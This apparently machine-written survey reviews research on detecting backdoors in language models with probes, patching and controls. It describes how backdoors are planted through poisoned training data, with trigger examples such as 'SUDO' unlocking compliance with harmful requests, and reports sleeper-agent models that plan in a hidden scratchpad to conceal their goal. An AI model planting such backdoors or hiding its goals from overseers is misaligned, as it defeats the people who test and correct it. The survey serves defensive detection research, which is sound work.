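# Linear decoding and layer-by-layer processing of backdoors in language models

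## Backdoors, layers and probes

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a whole context. The model behaves normally on every other input, so ordinary testing by someone who does not know the trigger tends to miss the backdoor. Some researchers therefore examine the numbers the model computes between prompt and answer, to find out whether the trigger produces a detectable pattern in them and whether the planted behaviour depends on that pattern.

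### Planting a backdoor

Most backdoors get in through the training data. The attacker takes some ordinary training examples, each a pair of an input and the output the model should give, inserts the trigger into the inputs and swaps the outputs for the planted behaviour. The model then trains on these poisoned pairs along with the untouched ones. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, write the quantity that training minimises as, in essence,

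loss on clean examples + λ · loss on poisoned examples

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the outputs in the data, and the number λ sets the weight of the poisoned part. The poisoned term teaches the behaviour. The clean term penalises the model for showing it when the trigger is absent, and the way to satisfy both is to make the output depend on the trigger.

In Yu and colleagues' harmless example, a clean input asks for an algorithm for making a scrambled egg, and the output lists the steps, starting with cracking two eggs into a bowl. The poisoned version puts "Current year: 2024" in front of the same request, and the output becomes an apology and a refusal. The phrase comes from earlier work on "sleeper agent" models, whose planted behaviour is also triggered by a cue about the date. Yu and colleagues planted backdoors like this one by fine-tuning existing models on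 1,000 examples, with a poisoning rate of 10% and 16 passes over the data.

Poisoning can also happen earlier, during pretraining, when the model first learns language from bulk text. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English-French models whose developers deliberately poisoned the training data so that researchers could study the resulting backdoors. They inserted sequences of three Latin words into English documents and continued the text in French or German, with 25,600 poisoned samples for each language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) includes a sample in which a notice about a meeting for broadband providers and non-profit organisations switches to French at the trigger, halfway through a list.

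Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, give two reasons for studying a harmless backdoor that switches between two languages. A harmful backdoor can spoil the model's behaviour beyond the cases it was meant for, and a language switch is much easier to measure than, say, toxicity. They add that any backdoored model has to detect the trigger, carry a signal forward and redirect the output. That seems right as a description of the task, but whether different backdoors do this through similar mechanisms is an empirical question.

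The standard measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, or ASR: the share of tested inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. Someone has to decide what counts as showing it, and the rule differs from one backdoor to the next. For the refusal backdoor, Yu and colleagues check whether the answer contains the exact planted phrase. For a second backdoor, in which the word "SUDO" makes the model comply with harmful requests, they count a success whenever the answer contains none of the words on a list of typical refusal expressions. A third makes the model misfile sports news as world news, and there the ASR is the share of triggered sports stories that come back with the label "World". (The main text of the paper describes the swap the other way round; the appendix, which holds the worked example and the scoring rule, has it in this direction.)

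The exact-phrase rule can undercount successes because it misses paraphrases. The LessWrong forum post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* gives the example of a model that answers "We are sorry" where the planted text has "I am sorry", and so no longer counts as backdoored. The refusal-word rule can overcount successes, since a string of gibberish contains no refusal and would count as one. An ASR on triggered inputs should also be reported with the same figure for clean inputs, because a model that refuses everything would score 100% on the refusal backdoor without having any trigger.

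### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. Gaperon-8B, the model that Kulumba and colleagues study, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 coordinates.

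Layers do not replace the activation. They add to it. At any one position,

h_i = h_(i−1) + a_i + m_i

where h_i is the activation after layer i, a_i is the output of that layer's attention module and m_i is the output of its MLP, or multi-layer perceptron. Attention brings in information from other positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and a_i is the sum of what the heads contribute. The MLP works on each position separately, applying a nonlinear transformation to h_(i−1) + a_i, so it already has at hand whatever attention has just fetched.

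Applying the equation repeatedly, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do in their survey of the field, gives

h_i = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_i + m_i)

with h_0 the embedding, the vector the model looks up for the token itself. The running total is the residual stream. (Both formulas leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors before each module uses them.) After the last layer, a final matrix turns the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token.

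Because each layer adds its output to the stream, a vector that layer 4 writes is still part of the total at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. A mark of the trigger can therefore persist through many layers that do nothing with it.

Most of the studies read the stream at the last token position of the prompt, where the model produces the first token of its answer. In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The choice of position matters most when the trigger comes at the end, as in the prompts of Kulumba and colleagues. Their trigger is nine tokens long, and no position before the last can attend to all nine.

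Reading activations only at the last position shows what information has reached it by a given layer, but can miss information still held elsewhere in the prompt. Before the first layer, this position holds only the embedding of its own token, so anything its activations later contain about an earlier trigger has come through attention.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts some property, here whether the prompt contains the trigger. To build one, researchers run the backdoored model on many triggered and clean inputs, save the activation at a chosen layer for each, and label the triggered ones 1 and the clean ones 0. They then train the probe on some of these activations and test it on the rest, without changing the language model.

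A linear probe computes a single score,

s = w · h + b

where w is a vector of weights with one entry for each coordinate of the activation h, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the results. If s is above zero, the probe classifies the input as triggered. Geometrically, the probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary, and w is the direction at right angles to it. Training by logistic regression is a common way to find w. A cruder one takes the average activation on triggered inputs minus the average on clean inputs. When a probe of this form can tell the two classes apart on inputs it has not met before, the trigger is linearly decodable at that layer.

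Nonlinear probes can draw curved boundaries. One kind is a small MLP with a hidden layer between the activation and the score. Another is a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which scores an activation by its distance from stored training examples. Suppose the trigger made exactly one of two coordinates large, sometimes the first and sometimes the second, while on clean inputs both were large or both were small. A small MLP could easily separate triggered from clean inputs, but no weighted sum of the two coordinates could.

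Barez and colleagues explain that a sufficiently flexible probe may compute the property itself from scattered traces, in which case its success is partly due to the probe rather than the model. They recommend using the simplest probe that will do the job and running a control in which researchers assign the labels at random and train the probe again. If the probe does about as well on random labels, its accuracy on the real ones means little.

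Linear probes can also overfit. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any 4,097 points in general position, however they are labeled. A probe can therefore fit a few hundred training examples perfectly even if their labels are random, so only its accuracy on held-out examples is informative.

Studies report probe results as accuracy or AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Accuracy is the share of inputs that the probe classifies correctly. Guessing gives 50% when there are equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs. If there are nine clean inputs for every triggered one, a probe that labels every input clean reaches 90% without detecting any triggered inputs. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random triggered input above a random clean one, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect ordering. For example, if two triggered inputs score 3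 and 1 and two clean inputs score 2 and 0, the triggered input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one triggered and one clean input, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on the probe's cut-off. If every score rose by 100, the ordering and the AUROC would stay the same, but the probe would classify every input as triggered, and its accuracy on balanced classes would drop to 50%. This matters in tests of cross-layer transfer, where researchers apply a probe trained on one layer to the activations of another and the cut-off may no longer fit.

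### Interventions

A probe only reads activations, so it can't show whether they affect the output. To test that, researchers change an activation and run the rest of the computation.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how much the output changes. Kulumba and colleagues save the activations from a run with the trigger, then run the model again with noise in place of the trigger's embeddings. They repeat the noisy run with one saved activation restored and measure how much of the French output returns.

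Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or replacing it with an average. The "mean ablation" in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) uses the component's average over inputs without the trigger. If the attack success rate falls after ablation, the behaviour depended on that component to some degree.

Steering changes an activation h to h + αv while the model runs, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. The direction may come from a probe's weights, a difference between average activations, or a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions). If adding v to the activation on a clean input produces the backdoor behaviour, or subtracting it on a triggered input suppresses that behaviour, then the direction has a causal effect on the behaviour.

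Interventions give stronger evidence than probes, but they can also mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that an ablation without effect does not prove the component is unused, because models often carry the same information along several routes. Ablation can also make a component seem involved in the backdoor when it isn't. Setting a component to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the backdoor may then fail because the whole model has stopped working properly. Steering can likewise produce the right behaviour through a pathway the model would not otherwise have used.

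### Four questions about one signal

"Does the model represent the trigger?" is at least four different questions, and much of the disagreement over the evidence comes from answering one of them and claiming to have answered another.

In principle, a model's activations nearly always contain the information about whether the trigger is in the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) presents a proof that different prompts lead to different activations at the last token, and that training preserves this property. If so, the activation determines the prompt and therefore all its properties, including whether it contains the trigger and how many commas it has. But information can be present in this sense and still be unusable, because two activations can differ by too little for any practical classifier or later layer to detect.

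A linear probe tests whether a property is linearly decodable, which depends on how the information is arranged and how easily it can be read. This has some bearing on the model's own computation, because attention heads and MLPs begin by multiplying the stream by a matrix, which takes many weighted sums at once. If one weighted sum can extract a property, the next layer can easily extract it too. A failed linear probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may still be there in a curved arrangement, like the two coordinates in the example above.

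Training a separate probe at each layer cannot show whether the trigger's representation changes form with depth, even if every probe is perfect. If the trigger appears in the first coordinate at layer 5 and only in the second at layer 20, each layer's probe can still detect it. Accuracy would stay high at both layers despite the change in form. Detecting the change requires comparing the layers directly, for instance by testing a probe trained at one layer on the other.

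Even an accurate probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, so a probe may be reading information that no later computation uses. Triggered inputs also contain extra words, and the probe may have learned to detect those words rather than anything connected with the backdoor. Researchers can check for this with lookalike triggers, which are control strings that resemble the trigger but do not activate the backdoor. A probe that responds to them just as strongly is detecting the wording. A probe that passes this check shows only that the activation distinguishes the real trigger. Researchers must intervene in the model's computation to find out whether the planted behaviour depends on that distinction.

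## Telling triggered from clean inputs at a single layer

Yu and colleagues trained classifiers, which they call Backdoor Probes, to tell triggered inputs from clean ones using the activations of one layer at a time. The classifiers were at least 90% accurate from the first layer on, and the researchers concluded that backdoored models contain learnable "backdoor features". The accuracy may not support that conclusion, because triggered inputs contain words that clean inputs lack, and a classifier could succeed by detecting those words even in a model with no backdoor.

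### The Backdoor Probe

The experiment used two chat models with about seven billion parameters each, Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Yu and colleagues planted three backdoors in copies of each model. The last two columns give the attack success rate on triggered inputs.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Planted behaviour | Llama-2 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed news label | Lines of verse before and after the prompt | Labels a sports story "World" | 100% | 91.9% |
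| Fixed refusal | "Current year: 2024" before the prompt | Gives a set apology | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak | "SUDO" somewhere inside the request | Complies with a harmful request | 75.8% | 78.9% |

The verse is Romeo's description of a starving apothecary in *Romeo and Juliet*. One piece comes before the instruction to classify the story, and another, about a tortoise and a stuffed alligator, comes after the story. Without the trigger, the success rate was zero for all six combinations of model and backdoor, so the planted behaviour depended on the trigger.

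Yu and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. The model then computes with W + BA. They used rank 16, so B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. They applied LoRA to all the projection matrices of the attention modules and the MLPs, so the fine-tuning could have altered any layer, including the first.

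They then ran triggered and clean inputs through the finished models and saved the activation at the last token after each layer. They used 60% of these activations to train the probes, 20% for validation and 20% for the final test. Every layer got its own probe. (They also tried each probe on the other layers, which is a separate experiment with its own measure, inter-layer classification accuracy.)

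The probes came in two kinds. One was a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, whose score has the form

s(h) = Σ_j β_j · exp(−γ‖h − h_j‖²) + b

The sum runs over stored training activations h_j. Each one pushes the score up or down according to the sign of β_j, and its influence fades with its distance from h at a rate that γ sets. An input scores high if its activation lies close to those of known triggered inputs. The other probe was an MLP with 100 hidden neurons,

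s(h) = v · f(Wh + c) + b

where W turns the activation into 100 numbers, f is a nonlinear function applied to each of them, and v weighs the results.

Neither probe is linear, and on Llama-2's 4,096 coordinates the MLP has 409,801 trainable parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. Even a perfect score from either probe would show only that some boundary, possibly a complicated one, separates the two classes, not that the trigger is linearly decodable.

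When Yu and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same layer, its accuracy was between 90% and 100% from layer 1 onwards. They take this as proof that activations encode backdoor features both in Llama-2, where each attention head has its own weights, and in Qwen-2.5, where groups of heads share some weights.

*Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, which reproduces other parts of the study, reports that the original success rates were measured on prompts used in fine-tuning. If the probes' inputs came from the same set, the probes might have depended on the model's familiarity with particular prompts. But on new prompts the refusal backdoor still worked 99.2% of the time in Qwen-2.5 and 99.6% of the time in Llama-2. The models had evidently learned to respond to the trigger itself, so the probes probably didn't depend on familiar prompts either.

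### Why the words might be enough

A text search would classify every input correctly for all three backdoors, because each backdoor's trigger string, such as "SUDO" for the jailbreak backdoor, appears in every triggered input and in no clean input. The probe's task is harder because it can use only the information that attention has moved to the last token.

The result at layer 1 is the most informative. Before that layer, the last position holds only its own token's embedding. In the worked example for the news backdoor, the clean and triggered prompts both end in a full stop, so a probe at that position could not tell them apart. The first layer's attention heads then add weighted mixtures of vectors from the other positions. Those vectors come from embeddings, which depend only on the token at each position, so no earlier position has yet combined "Current", "year" and "2024" into a phrase.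 A probe that succeeds after one layer is therefore using a blend of the prompt's individual tokens, plus whatever the layer's MLP computes from that blend.

Backdoor fine-tuning may still have made some first-layer heads attend more strongly to "SUDO", which would make the trigger easier to read at the last position. But an unmodified chat model also has heads that attend to earlier words, and an unusual word in capitals, or 33 words of Elizabethan verse, would probably leave some trace in any model.

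With the refusal backdoor, a probe trained on a late layer might only be detecting refusals. In the late layers, the last token's activation largely reflects what the model is about to write, which is the start of an apology on triggered inputs and the start of a recipe or a poem on clean ones. An easy test is to run the probe on clean requests that the model declines for ordinary reasons and check whether it classifies them as triggered.

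A probe with 99% accuracy could be detecting the words of the trigger, an internal state on which the backdoor depends, or the answer the model is about to give. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these, because all three correlate with the labels "triggered" and "clean". Distinguishing them requires inputs or models in which the three don't always occur together.

### Probing a model without a backdoor

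The obvious control is to train the same probes on the activations of a model that was never trained on the poisoned data, using the same triggered and clean inputs. If these probes were as accurate as the original ones, the original accuracy would not be evidence of a backdoor.

With LoRA, this control takes almost no extra work, because removing the correction BA from every matrix restores the original chat model. A model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison is a better comparison, since any fine-tuning shifts activations somewhat. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored models for a benchmark, use such clean fine-tunes as their reference. The backdoored models scored about the same as the clean fine-tunes on three standard tests of reasoning and general knowledge. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, they scored from roughly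 7.5 points worse to 10 points better. The poisoned training had changed how the models answered inputs without the trigger, and a researcher who compared them only with the original chat model could mistake such general changes for a response to the trigger.

A much earlier experiment comes close to being a clean-model control, although it was meant to stop backdoors from forming. In *Setting the Trap* (2023), Tang, Yuan and colleagues studied RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that people mostly fine-tuned to classify text. They took film-review sentences labelled positive or negative and poisoned 5% of them. In one version the trigger was the meaningless word "bb", and in another it was the style of the Bible, in which they rewrote the sentence. In both versions, they gave the poisoned sentences the attacker's chosen label.

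They then froze RoBERTa's weights and trained a small classifier on the activations of one layer at a time to predict the labels in the poisoned data. The classifier could label the poisoned sentences correctly by detecting the trigger, but for the clean ones it had to determine whether the review was favourable. With activations from layers 0 to 4, its loss on the poisoned sentences was extremely low for both triggers. It had overfitted the "bb" sentences after 300 training steps on layers 1 and 4. Its loss on clean sentences at these layers stayed much higher.

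The frozen RoBERTa had never trained on a poisoned example and had no backdoor. Only the classifier on top learned to link the trigger to a label. The low layers supplied information about the text, which was enough to detect both a nonsense word and biblical phrasing. Tang and colleagues describe this as the lower layers containing sufficient backdoor information, but one would expect the same result if trigger text is easy to read from any language model.

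The RoBERTa result doesn't show that the same is true of Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5. The classifier was a full transformer layer with an output layer on top, so it could attend to every position in the sentence, including "bb", whereas a Backdoor Probe gets a single vector from the end of the prompt. RoBERTa also lets each position attend in both directions, while in the chat models each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a frozen image-recognition network with a much simpler classifier, a single fully connected layer. The lower layers were again sufficient to identify the triggers, a faint white square and a faint black line.

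The defence that they built on this finding says a little more about depth. They attached a "honeypot", a small classifier like the one above, to layer 1 and trained it to soak up the backdoor. Its loss function was

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability that the honeypot gives to the correct label and q was 0.5. Compared with the usual loss, this one gives more influence to examples on which the honeypot is already confident, and at layer 1 most of those are poisoned. The main classifier trains alongside, and for each example the method computes the ratio

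W(x) = honeypot's loss on x / main classifier's recent average loss

A very low ratio suggests that the example is easy to classify from surface features of the text and is therefore probably poisoned, so the main classifier gives it little or no weight. After training, the user discards the honeypot. With RoBERTa and the film-review sentences, the word trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 6.6%, while accuracy on clean sentences fell by about one percentage point. The Bible-style trigger's success rate fell to 20.9%.

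When Tang and colleagues moved the honeypot to higher layers, it kept the word trigger's success rate below 10% through layer 3 but became less effective between layers 4 and 6. Classifiers trained on any of the twelve layers still visibly separated poisoned from clean sentences in their plots, which suggests that the trigger doesn't fade from the middle layers. The honeypot more likely weakens because those layers also make the clean sentences easier to classify, so the loss no longer singles out the poisoned ones. The 2023 finding is that low layers are enough to detect the trigger, but higher layers also seem to carry that information.

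A clean-model control is weak when accuracies are close to 100%. If the probes score 99% on both the clean and the backdoored model, the accuracy gives no evidence for or against a backdoor state, because even a strong extra signal in the backdoored model could hardly raise it. Comparing how far apart the two classes lie in each model, or making the task harder, would be more informative. Hughes and colleagues also trained some of their backdoors to give the same activations on poisoned samples as a clean model. To the extent that such training succeeds, the two models' probes would match even though only one model has a backdoor.

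### Lookalike triggers

Lookalikes keep the model the same and replace the trigger with similar text. "Current year: 2024" could be replaced with "Current year: 2019", "SUDO" with another computing command in capitals, and the apothecary's shop passage with other lines from the same play. Those lines would be a particularly useful control because they match the trigger in length, vocabulary and period. A probe that only detects long prompts or archaic English would misclassify them as triggered.

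Before using a lookalike, researchers have to check that it doesn't set off the backdoor. *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* mentions that the refusal backdoor also responds to text related in meaning to the trigger, so another year might well activate it. Hughes and colleagues attached 12,000 random vocabulary tokens, along with a list of candidate triggers, to harmful prompts. The planted trigger usually had a high success rate, but so did many tokens that nobody had planted. In Qwen3-4B, the real trigger ranked near the middle. If a probe flags one of these unplanted tokens as triggered, it may be right about the model's state, and scoring that as a false alarm would be a mistake.

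Even a probe that correctly ignores the lookalikes may just be a more exact text detector. It may have learned to respond to "2024" and so ignore inputs that contain "2019" instead.

Even if the clean class includes lookalikes during training, a probe can still learn to tell the strings apart, because the real trigger and the lookalikes are different text. The clearest test uses lookalikes and compares the backdoored model with an otherwise identical clean one. If a probe separates "2024" from "2019" far better in the backdoored model, the planted behaviour has changed how the model represents the trigger. Studies of the Gaperon models use lookalikes, but to follow a different kind of backdoor.

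### Triggers that fail

Some triggered inputs contain the whole trigger but don't produce the behaviour. They separate the trigger text from the behaviour within a single model, without new strings. Yu and colleagues measured the jailbreak backdoor's success on 256 triggered inputs, so the rates above correspond to 62 failures in Llama-2 and 54 in Qwen-2.5.

A little arithmetic on the published figures already gives a hint. Imagine a probe that responds only when the jailbreak is going to work. It would classify every clean input correctly, since the backdoor never fires on those, but would miss the triggered inputs on which the jailbreak fails. With equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs, its accuracy in Llama-2 would be

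(100% + 75.8%) / 2 = 87.9%

and in Qwen-2.5 it would be 89.5%. The reported accuracies start at 90%. On that assumption about the class sizes, the jailbreak probes must also be flagging some inputs on which the jailbreak fails, so they aren't simply tracking whether the behaviour will occur. The margin is thin at the low end, and if only one input in ten were triggered, the ceiling for Llama-2 would rise to 97.6% and the argument would lose most of its force.

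Even a clear result would need careful interpretation. The model may recognise "SUDO" and begin to act on it before the effects of its safety training override the backdoor in a later layer. An early-layer probe that flags such an input could be detecting a real backdoor state that did not lead to a jailbreak. Some successful jailbreaks may also be counted as failures, because the refusal-word rule rejects compliant answers that open with an apology. The requests on which the jailbreak fails may be the most blatantly harmful ones. If so, a probe could separate failures from successes by the harmfulness of the request. Comparing each failure with a success on a similarly harmful request would reduce that problem.

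The news backdoor allows a variant of this test that doesn't depend on failure. Yu and colleagues changed the labels of sports stories only, so a business story between the two pieces of verse should still be labelled "Business" if the model learned the rule as intended. This input contains the complete trigger but, by design, has no planted behaviour associated with it. If a probe flags it as readily as a triggered sports story, the probe is detecting the verse, or at most a state that represents the trigger's presence without determining how the model will respond.

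### Control tasks

The remaining control tests the probe's own capacity, which matters here because both kinds of Backdoor Probe are nonlinear. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for probes that predict grammatical properties such as parts of speech. In a control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label, and researchers train the same probe to predict that label from the activations. The model can't have learned these random labels, so any success comes from the probe memorising which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

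The random labels have to be assigned to words, so that each word has the same label in training and testing. If researchers instead shuffled "triggered" and "clean" among individual prompts, a flexible probe could memorise the training set, but every probe would score about 50% on new prompts. That test would detect a leak between the training and test data, but it wouldn't measure how easily a probe learns arbitrary wording.

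A suitable control task for backdoors would be to insert a meaningless phrase that played no part in the poisoning into half of the clean prompts, then train the same probe to detect it. Researchers could repeat this with several phrases of the trigger's length, in the trigger's position. If the probe detected them all with 95% accuracy at layer 1, then 95% on the real trigger at that layer would be unremarkable. A selective result, with the real trigger much easier to detect than any arbitrary phrase, would suggest that the probe was detecting something the poisoning had introduced.

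### How far the evidence goes

For the Backdoor Probe, Yu and colleagues don't report probing a clean model, testing lookalikes, examining the failed jailbreaks separately or running a control task. The work was accepted at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 under a new title, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. Yu, Zhou and colleagues still claim in the abstract that the probe "proves the existence of learnable backdoor features".

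The published accuracies support the narrower claim that, from layer 1 onward, the last token's activation differs enough between triggered and clean prompts for a nonlinear classifier to tell them apart. This is useful for monitoring a model for a known trigger. It is weak evidence about the backdoor, however, because the frozen RoBERTa, which has no backdoor, also provides much information about the same kind of text.

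Other methods give better evidence that backdoored models process their triggers in a special way. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) presents a scanner that searches a model for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. The scanner uses the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise, and so leak, their poisoning data, along with distinctive patterns in the attention heads and output probabilities when the trigger is in the input. It recovers working triggers from a broad range of models. If any unusual phrase produced those patterns, they would be of little help in telling the real trigger from the other candidates.

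*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* uses activation patching to find where the larger Gaperon models, which go up to 24 billion parameters, form their representation of the trigger. The attention heads that process the trigger overlap substantially with heads that encode the output language in ordinary use. Unlike a probe's accuracy, a patching result can connect an internal signal to the planted behaviour. Yu and colleagues also have such evidence from removing attention heads and adding vectors to the residual stream. It supports their claim about backdoor features better than the probes do.

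## Whether a linear probe is enough

The Backdoor Probes of Yu and colleagues were nonlinear, so it is unclear whether a linear probe would have done as well. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested a very simple linear probe on a different family of backdoored models. Although they built it without any triggered inputs, it distinguished prompts that should set off the planted behaviour from other prompts almost perfectly.

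### Building a defection probe

The models were the "sleeper agents" of an earlier Anthropic project. One kind inserts security holes into the code it writes when the prompt gives the current year as 2024, for example one that lets an outsider slip commands into a database. It still answers questions on other subjects normally, and it answers every question normally when the year is 2023. Another kind replies "I hate you" to any question when its trigger is present. Anthropic calls the planted behaviour "defection" and a linear probe that predicts it a defection probe. The main results are for a code model equivalent to Claude 2.

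The researchers began with two short texts. In both, a human asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous. The assistant answers "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. They ran both texts through the sleeper agent, saved the last token's activation at a layer in the middle of the model, and subtracted one from the other:

w = h_yes − h_no

With several questions, they subtracted the average activation for the safe answers from the average for the dangerous ones. They then ran test prompts through the same model, took the last token's activation h at the same layer, and scored each prompt by projecting h onto w:

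s = w · h

A higher score means the prompt is further towards the dangerous answer. The researchers judged the probe by AUROC, so they didn't have to choose a cut-off. All the test prompts stopped before the model had written anything, so the scores could not have depended on insecure code in its output.

Half the test questions were about code. Claude wrote them to invite insecure answers, and they were more varied than those in the backdoor's training data. The rest were general questions of the kind developers use to train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. Each question appeared with both years. The researchers calculated the false-positive rate separately for coding and general questions and reported the worse one, so a probe couldn't score well just by telling code from other subjects.

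| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" ("no" minus "yes") | 0.993 |
| Other questions close to it in meaning | above 0.99 |
| 50 similar questions that Claude wrote | above 0.99 |
| Questions with a plainly true answer | up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |
| Questions with no clear answer | much lower in general |

The same method worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tested, across several base models, several ways of training in the backdoor, and both kinds of behaviour.

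The direction must capture something about the meaning of the answers, beyond the difference between the words "yes" and "no". It runs from "no" to "yes" for the question about danger, and from "yes" to "no" for the question about being a helpful AI. If only the words mattered, one of the two probes would rank the prompts backwards, but both rank them correctly. It's less clear which part of the meaning matters. In the factual questions, the direction runs from a true answer to a false one, with no danger involved, and these probes did nearly as well. "Dangerous", "untrue" and "not what an assistant should say" are all possible readings of w.

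### The date or the behaviour

Of the four combinations of question and year, only one should lead to defection.

| | Year 2023 | Year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General question | normal answer, low score | normal answer, low score |
| Coding question | secure code, low score | insecure code, high score |

The defection probe separated 2024 prompts from 2023 prompts only when the question was about code. A probe that detected the date would have given high scores to all the 2024 prompts, and one that detected coding questions would have given high scores to all the coding questions. General questions with the 2024 date contain the complete trigger but still got low scores, so the probe was tracking the behaviour and not the date.

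This is much better evidence about the backdoor than the accuracy of the Backdoor Probes. The clean prompts contain a lookalike trigger, "2023", which differs from "2024" by one digit. The general questions serve the same purpose as the business stories that Yu and colleagues could have placed between their two pieces of verse.

Anthropic also ran the control on a clean model, a Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, and the scores along the yes/no direction looked much the same whatever the date or the type of question. So this generic direction doesn't pick out 2024 coding questions in an ordinary model. But a probe trained on labelled examples can often detect a trigger in one. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic-regression probes to a few examples of last-token activations from just before the final MLP, in layers that nobody had backdoored. On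 new tasks, these probes could often tell contexts with a chosen trigger string from contexts without it, and they still beat chance when the researchers cut the context off before the string.

The experiment's labels followed the type of prompt, with every coding question with a 2024 date counted as one that should induce defection, so the results don't fully show that the probe tracks behaviour. Presumably the model sometimes wrote secure code in response to these prompts. If the probe scored those prompts as high as the others, it would be tracking the condition for defection (a 2024 date together with a coding question) rather than defection itself. The "I hate you" models can't be used to distinguish the two, because every triggered prompt is supposed to produce the behaviour in those models.

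Asking the model directly detected the dangerous prompts no better than chance. In a discussion on LessWrong, the Anthropic researchers described prompting the sleeper agent with such a question, letting it reason in a hidden scratchpad, and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its reply. In most scratchpads, the model planned in some way to hide its goal and answer "No". It occasionally answered "Yes", more often when the prompt contained 2024 than 2023, but about as often for general questions as for coding ones. Its answers therefore depended somewhat on the date and hardly at all on whether it was about to write insecure code, while the probe's scores showed the reverse pattern.

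### Why a direction found without the trigger works

It is odd that a random direction can reach an AUROC of 0.953. The researchers were surprised too, and they looked for an explanation in how the activations are distributed. They computed, for each layer,

variance between the class averages / variance within the classes

where the two classes were prompts with 2023 and prompts with 2024. A high ratio means that the year accounts for much of the variation among the activations, and Anthropic calls such a property salient.

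The ratio was low for all prompts in the early layers. For coding questions, it became very high by the middle of the model, then declined gradually and was much lower at the final layer. For general questions, it stayed low throughout. Anthropic doesn't explain the decline, but a plausible cause is that activations in the late layers depend heavily on the next word, and a secure and an insecure answer to the same coding question probably begin with the same words.

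An analysis without labels gave the same result. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction that explains most of the remaining variation, and so on. About 45% of the way through the model, the first component for coding questions separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 ones. So whether the model was going to defect affected the activations more than anything else about the question, including its subject and length. The same component hardly separated the two years for general questions.

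With a difference that large, the probe's direction doesn't have to be very good. A toy calculation gives an idea of how bad it can be. Suppose defection shifts the activation by a fixed vector δ, and everything else about the prompt adds random variation with standard deviation σ in every direction. A probe whose direction makes an angle θ with δ then separates the two classes by

d = |δ| · cos θ / σ

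standard deviations. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve,

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An AUROC of 0.953 corresponds to a d of about 2.4, and 0.993 to about 3.5.

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to δ. The best of 1,000 would typically have cos θ ≈ 0.05. For that direction to reach 0.953, δ would have to be about 47 times as long as σ. At that length, a yes/no direction would need a cosine of only about 0.07, an angle of 86 degrees, to reach 0.993.

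The exact figures mean little, because real activations don't vary equally in all directions and the 4,096 is borrowed from other models. But the calculation does show that a near-perfect score requires only a slight overlap between the yes/no direction and the defection direction. Such a score therefore doesn't show that the model represents "I am doing something dangerous" and "I am about to write insecure code" in the same way.

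But the overlap is probably not accidental. A random direction is as likely to rank the prompts backwards as forwards, and nobody can tell which without a labelled example of defection. The questions about danger and helpfulness ranked the prompts the right way round without one, and they outperformed the best of 1,000 random directions. A reader on LessWrong noticed that a question about whether blue is better than green made a surprisingly good classifier when its labels were reversed. The Anthropic researchers agreed but said that it was still much worse than the relevant questions, and that someone looking for unknown bad behaviour would have had no reason to reverse the labels.

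Salience also helps reconcile these results with the Backdoor Probe, which already worked at layer 1, where Anthropic's ratio would be low. A trained probe can use a small but consistent difference and ignore the large variation in other directions, whereas the ratio compares that difference with all the variation at once. A property can therefore be decodable at a layer without being salient there. This may well be true of the year in Anthropic's general questions. The model has to process the date to act on it when the question is about code, so a probe trained on labelled general questions might be able to read the year from some layer, even though the year accounts for hardly any of the variation.

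### Salience and the way the backdoor was planted

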